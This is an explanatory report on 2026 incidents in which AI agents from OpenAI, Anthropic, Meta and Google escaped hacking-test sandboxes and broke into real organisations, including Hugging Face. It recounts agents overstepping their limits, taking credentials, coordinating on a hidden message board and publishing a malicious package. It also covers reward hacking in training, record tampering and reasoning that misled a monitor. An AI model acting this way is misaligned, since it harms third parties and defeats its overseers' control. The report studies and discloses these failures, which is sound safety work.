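The sequence of the break-in is better established than the motives behind it, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed it from their own systems. Credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files also matched ones that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

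### Damage, detection and the investigators' own AI problem

According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets and had confirmed that the software packages it distributes were clean. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

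Beyond the five datasets, the agents also took source code and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace the stolen credentials and advise its users to change their access tokens as a precaution. Agents with a different aim could have used the same access to do far more damage.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew its source. Once the source was public, Bruce Schneier, who runs Schneier on Security, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent, since no person at OpenAI chose the target.

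Hugging Face detected the attack with a language model that sorts through the company's security signals to separate real threats from routine noise. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

At first, Hugging Face could tell only that the attacker was some kind of autonomous agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI's connection to the attack emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

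Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the recovered actions and work out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but they refused. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. GTG-1002 had exploited the same ambiguity by posing as security testers.

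Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model they can run themselves tested and ready before an attack, but it does not consider this an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle while working inside OpenAI, where the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI switched the classifiers off.

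## Why OpenAI did not stop the intrusion sooner

OpenAI staff noticed agents misusing the company's research systems in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026, before the agents first got into Hugging Face on 11 July. After the first two warnings, the agents still had their message board and their route to the internet. After the third, OpenAI repaired the affected software and restarted the tests within two days. Staff shut the tests down after a fourth warning on 19 July, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on its own six days earlier.

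### Four warnings and the decisions that followed

The behaviour began in training, weeks before the July tests. OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May, according to the timeline Willison compiled from a talk by the company's staff. The next day, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI says it didn't intend the task to be impossible. The agent tried to fetch the files through Artifactory, the package service that agents later used to get out. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file behind.

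On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credentials. By 26 May, they had also found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

That same day, agents on an unrelated project found six leaked Hugging Face tokens belonging to strangers through a separate web service that OpenAI let them use. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and run a relay program there. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though OpenAI has found no link between the two incidents.

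Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any decision that followed.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's numbered entry points to see which respond. The on-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. They then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had made themselves Artifactory administrators the day before, but responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

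OpenAI has not explained this advice. One likely reason is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skill, so the alarm may have seemed to show only that the test was working. The message board should still have looked odd, because OpenAI meant these agents to work alone.

People inside OpenAI knew about the general danger. On 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI's technical staff told a conference that a model's attacks could be intentional or unintentional, and might include trying to take full control of the system it ran on. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* called the risk he described "eerily similar" to what happened.

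Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised user account, along with plugins that let agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board as a side effect. On-call staff had known about the board for eight days, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or grasp how significant the communication was.

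The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day. The decision to resume is easier to understand if the leaders who made it thought they were dealing with one flaw in one service, since OpenAI had closed that flaw. But staff had also revoked the agents' credentials, so they must at least have suspected that agents under test had taken over one of the company's own systems.

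OpenAI describes no further alert until 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. At the time, agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research cluster, and much of the damage came after the alert. The agents read the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert and took control of the machine running Artifactory about an hour later. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert.

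Staff did not link this activity to Hugging Face until the next day, through the matching credentials. Hugging Face's evidence also included the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so its investigators might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have". The evidence better supports "should have", because by 27 June staff knew that agents were communicating without permission and using Artifactory to reach other systems, which was reason enough to stop the run and find out how they were doing it.

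### How training encouraged the behaviour

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records of past training and tests for the origins of the agents' behaviour. The research model behind most of the attack had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the model cheats and the grader misses it, the model learns to cheat.

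OpenAI found cases of this. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original code, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted the original code as its own work. The agent had briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine." Its submission received a high score.

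Another agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. A grader that checks only the displayed time would not penalize this. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training, because users often want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts.

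Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a rising rate in one run is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show how the model would have behaved if graders had caught the cheating.

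OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, which is useful for long and difficult work. In July 2026, OpenAI described the same trait in a new model. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

In ExploitGym, agents brought this persistence to 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, and OpenAI gave some of them a far larger reasoning allowance than its customers get. An agent with plenty of time and a task it could not solve had little to do except look for another way to pass.

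The message board probably came from another useful skill: OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and share results through an official tool. It believes some models kept doing this when the tool was switched off, by leaving notes wherever other agents might find them. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

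Once agents were in contact, they also adopted each other's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first took this as authorisation and ran the code.

The late-May warning therefore mattered more than it may have seemed at the time, because the research model was still in training and its agents could use the message board and the open route to the internet to get better scores. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, it erased the notes but did not change the model, and the model's agents had a new board within two days of the restart. Nobody can say whether halting the training in May would have prevented this, but each additional week of training gave the model more chances to earn rewards by using the board and the internet.

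### The safeguards missing from the tests

OpenAI ran the July tests without several protections that it uses elsewhere. After the incident, it tested them either on records of the attack or in new runs of ExploitGym.

| Safeguard | How it works | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Block dangerous hacking requests and answers | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe |
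| Production instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) | Tell the model to stay within bounds and control how it works | Attacks on off-limits infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review | A second model checks actions that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt tested |
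| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Other models read an agent's written reasoning and actions, then alert staff | The current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI switched off the classifiers because it needed to measure hacking skill. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and sends alerts, because such a monitor doesn't change the score. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but it had not extended the monitoring to these tests.

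OpenAI made all four findings itself, after it knew what had happened. The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI has not said how many attempts it ran. It also describes the set-up inconsistently, calling it the ChatGPT harness in some places and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. It would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, and a single agent both found the leaked tokens and uploaded the first malicious dataset. But fewer agents would have had less help from one another, and auto-review might have caught some of them.

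The monitoring result needs similar care because it refers to the system OpenAI was running in August, after it had expanded its monitoring. OpenAI could not simply have switched that system on in early July. For its investigation, OpenAI also tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, which made the known incident easier to find than a new one would be.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw agents make to tamper with their records affected the logs its monitors read. But in a pilot review earlier in 2026, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the testers it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production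 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Paging the security team earlier would also have helped only if someone had acted on the page. The people who received the 27 June alert correctly identified its source but let the tests continue.

### New rules and their cost

OpenAI's most direct answer to that failure is a 30-minute rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the responders needed a reason to stop the tests.

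The company also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a serious case should lead to a pause within about an hour. On 19 July, that took five and a half hours. The rule still depends on people following it under pressure, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended this requirement to all tool use by Astra. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the proportion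 varies widely by type of work.

OpenAI also now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions on the sandbox and another on the wider cluster. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox should still face the cluster's restrictions. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from this research environment.

OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Its revised incident plan sets clearer rules for which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. This addresses the gap in June, when the on-call staff knew about the message board but the leaders did not.

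All this delayed OpenAI's main work. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and safety, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI says the changes came at "great cost" but has not given a figure.

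### A second pause and the return to training

In September, the new restrictions failed too. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, BNN Bloomberg reported, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The agents had connected to another company's chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

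OpenAI had reduced the number of outside connections after July but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. It had its own agents attack these services, and in nearly all of them the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

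OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access, and announced this on 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that the training included reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the run that OpenAI held back in August has started. BNN Bloomberg's report refers only to training of the most advanced models in general.

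### Whether OpenAI treats the problem as too routine

Critics accept most of these repairs but think OpenAI has explained the incident too much as a series of ordinary engineering mistakes. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credited the company with good practical steps but complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" in the technical report, especially about decision making, safety culture and OpenAI's approach to alignment (making models behave as intended).

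There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. Shared credentials, a service with too much access and a warning that never reached the right people are ordinary problems with known remedies. The company also called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that its models could now cause a real loss of control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

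OpenAI's account is weakest where it describes the cause as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which it lists as impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI deliberately trains its models to be persistent, and it admits that, at the scale of its training, it can't ensure that every task is solvable in the intended way. Persistent models and impossible tasks are therefore likely to be present again, and agents had already messaged each other more than once.

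Later events, including the September escape, also count against a rare coincidence. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The count does not show how serious each case was, and some may have been trivial, but it suggests that agents often exceeded their limits, even if they seldom did so on the scale of the July intrusion.

OpenAI has also not explained why the late-May observations went no further or why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report omits the agents' instructions. Without them, it is hard to judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

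A dispute over dismissals has since added to doubts about OpenAI's safety culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact and says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the incident. It hasn't disclosed the specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three warned in a joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. If so, that would undermine the new escalation rules, which depend on staff reporting what they see.

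OpenAI's decision to train models without internet access suggests that it now partly agrees with its critics. It cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. It plans to keep the restriction until it thinks its safeguards can reduce the risk of unreleased models acting online without permission.

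## AI models attack real organisations from misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. It found a fourth in August. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed similar break-ins by their own models.

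All of these incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the security testing firm. Models in those tests could already reach the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a zero-day to reach Hugging Face from their sandbox.

### A simulation with a live connection

Each of Anthropic's cases began as a capture-the-flag exercise. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the open connection.

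The prompt also did not list which systems Claude could attack or limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had set these limits.

These two mistakes made each other worse. A model that relied on the prompt would treat any machine it found as part of the exercise, and its instructions did not put that machine off limits. Realistic details were little evidence that a target was real, because designers of hacking tests add them on purpose.

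The incidents occurred across seven runs. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours without the usual classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The four incidents

| Model | Real target | How it got in | Damage | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A machine belonging to a third party | A password listed in a file on the machine | Took more credentials, changed settings, read one person's personal information | It used up its computing allowance |
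| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Basic weaknesses in the company's web application | Took credentials and user records, deleted an account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Users of a public software registry, then a security company | A malicious package, then leaked credentials | 15 systems ran the package; the model entered a live database | The session timed out |
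| Internal research model | A company at a nearby network address | An exposed debugging page and SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It spent about 1,800 actions attacking the correct target without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company's website. There it downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left during attacks. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the site was real, but it never stopped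 because of this.

Mythos 5 went to the greatest lengths. It found instructions in the fictional company's files for new developers to install a particular Python package. PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, had no package with that name. If Mythos 5 published one, the fictional company's computers would install it and run the code inside it.

The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of its package.

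Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they were all scanners that security companies run to check new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but the model was already preparing another when its session ended.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but it then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them. When the security scanners installed its package, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

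A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web identified the package as mlflow-ui. The journalist Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14* that this was correct.

The internal research model lost its target partway through, when the test automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It ran experiments to test whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its original target belonged to other competitors. It broke into one of them, then recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

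The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and ran a command meant to end the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it found the route to the internet and broke into a stranger's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

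None of the four incidents required advanced hacking. In the first three incidents it found, Anthropic saw the models use only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. The open connection and the lack of live monitoring mattered more than the models' skill.

### A search that missed one case

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search them so it could disclose any incidents quickly. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it could reach at the time had not noticed the break-ins.

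The review left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while collecting records for METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The omitted runs included the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was the earliest of the four.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including records from model training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

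Raftari concludes that an audit's credibility is limited by its coverage. The second search covered far more and found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. But Anthropic relied on its own model to judge its own models' behaviour, and no outsider has checked how many cases such a search would miss.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Its models had been told to attack a target and wrongly assured that they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped by itself, but it cautioned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend.

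On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced much of this explanation. The company now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. These were biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

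Each model kept working on the exercise it had received. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and it did not conclude that the models had aims of their own.

The two explanations are compatible. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats the chance that an agent exceeds its scope on any one attempt as the probability that it tries to do so multiplied by the probability that its environment lets it succeed, so an incident requires both to be above zero. Anthropic's July account was mostly about the environment, and its September account was mostly about the agent's readiness to try.

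Bouke warns that the two can't be separated completely, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings offer. Here, the false statement in the prompt probably made the models more likely to attack, and the broken exit command kept Opus 4.6 in a test it was trying to leave.

### What happened when Anthropic replayed the incidents

Anthropic changed its mind mainly after a closer reading of what the models did and the reasons they wrote down. It also examined the models' internal activity and ran resampling experiments, in which researchers go back to a chosen point in the record of a run, change something the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then acts differently, the altered evidence probably mattered to its decision.

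Some replays started when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, with added signs that the network was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be on the real internet from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of replays, the same as without the signs. In one of them, it noted that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

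The researchers then added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, not a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. So it stopped when told that the target was real, but not when it only had good evidence of this. A careful human tester would hold off until certain that the target was fake.

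Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question while the original was busy with a task. But the original described 72 percent of the evidence as part of the simulation, so it had not simply ignored the issue.

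Mythos 5's answers also changed as the run went on. Researchers paused the record just after it had committed to the plan and asked whether its actions could affect real systems. It answered yes in up to 88 percent of replies, but almost never did so by the time it published the package. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

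Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. When it took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue, and found the same pattern in the two other models it studied closely. These results suggest that a single warning at the start of a 30-hour run would not be enough.

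Anthropic also replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. Its good behaviour in the original run, the most hopeful finding from July, may therefore have been luck. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

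Statements about permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than signs that the target was real. The model still interacted with the company's website in about two-thirds of replays after researchers added a public registration record for the site. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 almost never raised the question of authorisation itself, but when researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation.

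These experiments show what changes the models' behaviour more clearly than what the models believed. To investigate those beliefs, Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the translations contained signs that it was real. But the translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading.

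The replays also have limits, and Anthropic trusts them less than the models' written reasoning and answers. Each replay starts partway through a run, so the model begins with a history of bad behaviour that may encourage more of it. Other AI models classified most of the results, and people checked only some of them.

### How often newer models do the same

Anthropic also built new tests to measure how often its models would behave this way from the start. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a realistic simulated internet. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

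Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and the older Opus 4.7 in 22 percent. Anthropic presents Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 as an improvement. Both did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7, so there is no simple trend towards safer models. Anthropic doubts that the test can rank its models precisely.

The percentages don't estimate how often Claude would do this in ordinary use, because an automated auditor, itself an AI model, ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was right. A model may behave better when its target is real, or it may make the same mistake Mythos 5 made in the original incident.

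In a second test, some models tried to get out of their sandbox even though they had not been told to hack anything. The test used ordinary programming work that a model could finish only by getting past the edge of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as its worst production model in all of these tests, but by Anthropic's own count Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out more often, in 70 percent of runs.

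Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did in 38 percent of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding cheating during training contributed to the real attack.

### What may have gone wrong in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without a set of impossible tasks. On these tasks, Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It also trained a version with them, but employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy.

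It is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained Mythos 5 and continued the training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Claude's training may also have made it too ready to believe it is in a simulation. Many training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so this belief is often correct during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying it was in a simulation. In one example, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Anthropic found that this behaviour became rarer as training went on, and so does not think the training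 consistently rewarded it.

### Which safeguards would have blocked the attacks

Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of three of the incidents, leaving out the one involving Opus 4.6.

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
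| Offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The classifiers come with models that customers use, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. The instructions, which described an attack, were enough to trigger the classifiers. When Anthropic ran them on only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each incident, and one flag is enough to end a session. A customer would have found it very hard to get Claude to do any of this through those products.

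Anthropic runs its hacking tests without the classifiers or Claude Code's auto mode because both flag too much. Auto mode would have done little to stop the research model anyway, because it is instructed to allow normal capture-the-flag exercises and the model's attack looked much like one.

The offline monitor's failure is more worrying because the monitor, another Claude model, read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only Mythos 5's actions, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of them, up from about 1 percent. OpenAI found that monitoring its agents' reasoning would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's result shows that a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor.

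After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that stop a test as soon as a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic says these reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company already knew about those cases, as was also true with OpenAI's monitors.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and to employees who may share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks from September, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is a different METR review based solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

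### The cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had also attacked a real website. The circumstances closely resembled the Opus 4.7 incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. One model exploited what appeared to be a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

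Meta's case became public in early August. In a statement carried by Shepparton News, the company said that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

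Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into one company's system by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. Gemini reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

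Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases when it identified its target as a real company. Gemini had already broken in by then, but it still behaved better than Opus 4.7 if this account is right. Three stops are also more reassuring than the single stop by Anthropic's research model. However, Google has not published a technical report, and Raftari notes that the victims, the version of Gemini and the logs are not public. Google reportedly did not disclose the break-ins earlier because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage, so the public learned of them from a newspaper.

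### Irregular's account

In August, Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which focuses on one test. The test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a database. The engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, but their background check missed a little-known website with the same name.

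The instructions gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there. In a handful of runs, models from several developers targeted the real site, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that this rarity was part of why they were hard to notice. Monitoring was also difficult because a hacking test consists largely of suspicious activity, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything.

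Irregular describes all the public disclosures as the same underlying issue and traces it to a single test scenario. That fits the OpenAI case and the Opus 4.7 incident, but not everything Anthropic found. Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios and the fourth from another challenge. The malicious package had nothing to do with a company's name. All the cases had an open connection in common.

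The companies may not have agreed on whether that connection was a mistake. Irregular called it unintentional, but also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If one side expected a connection and the other told the model in the prompt that there was none, each could have thought its own part was correct.

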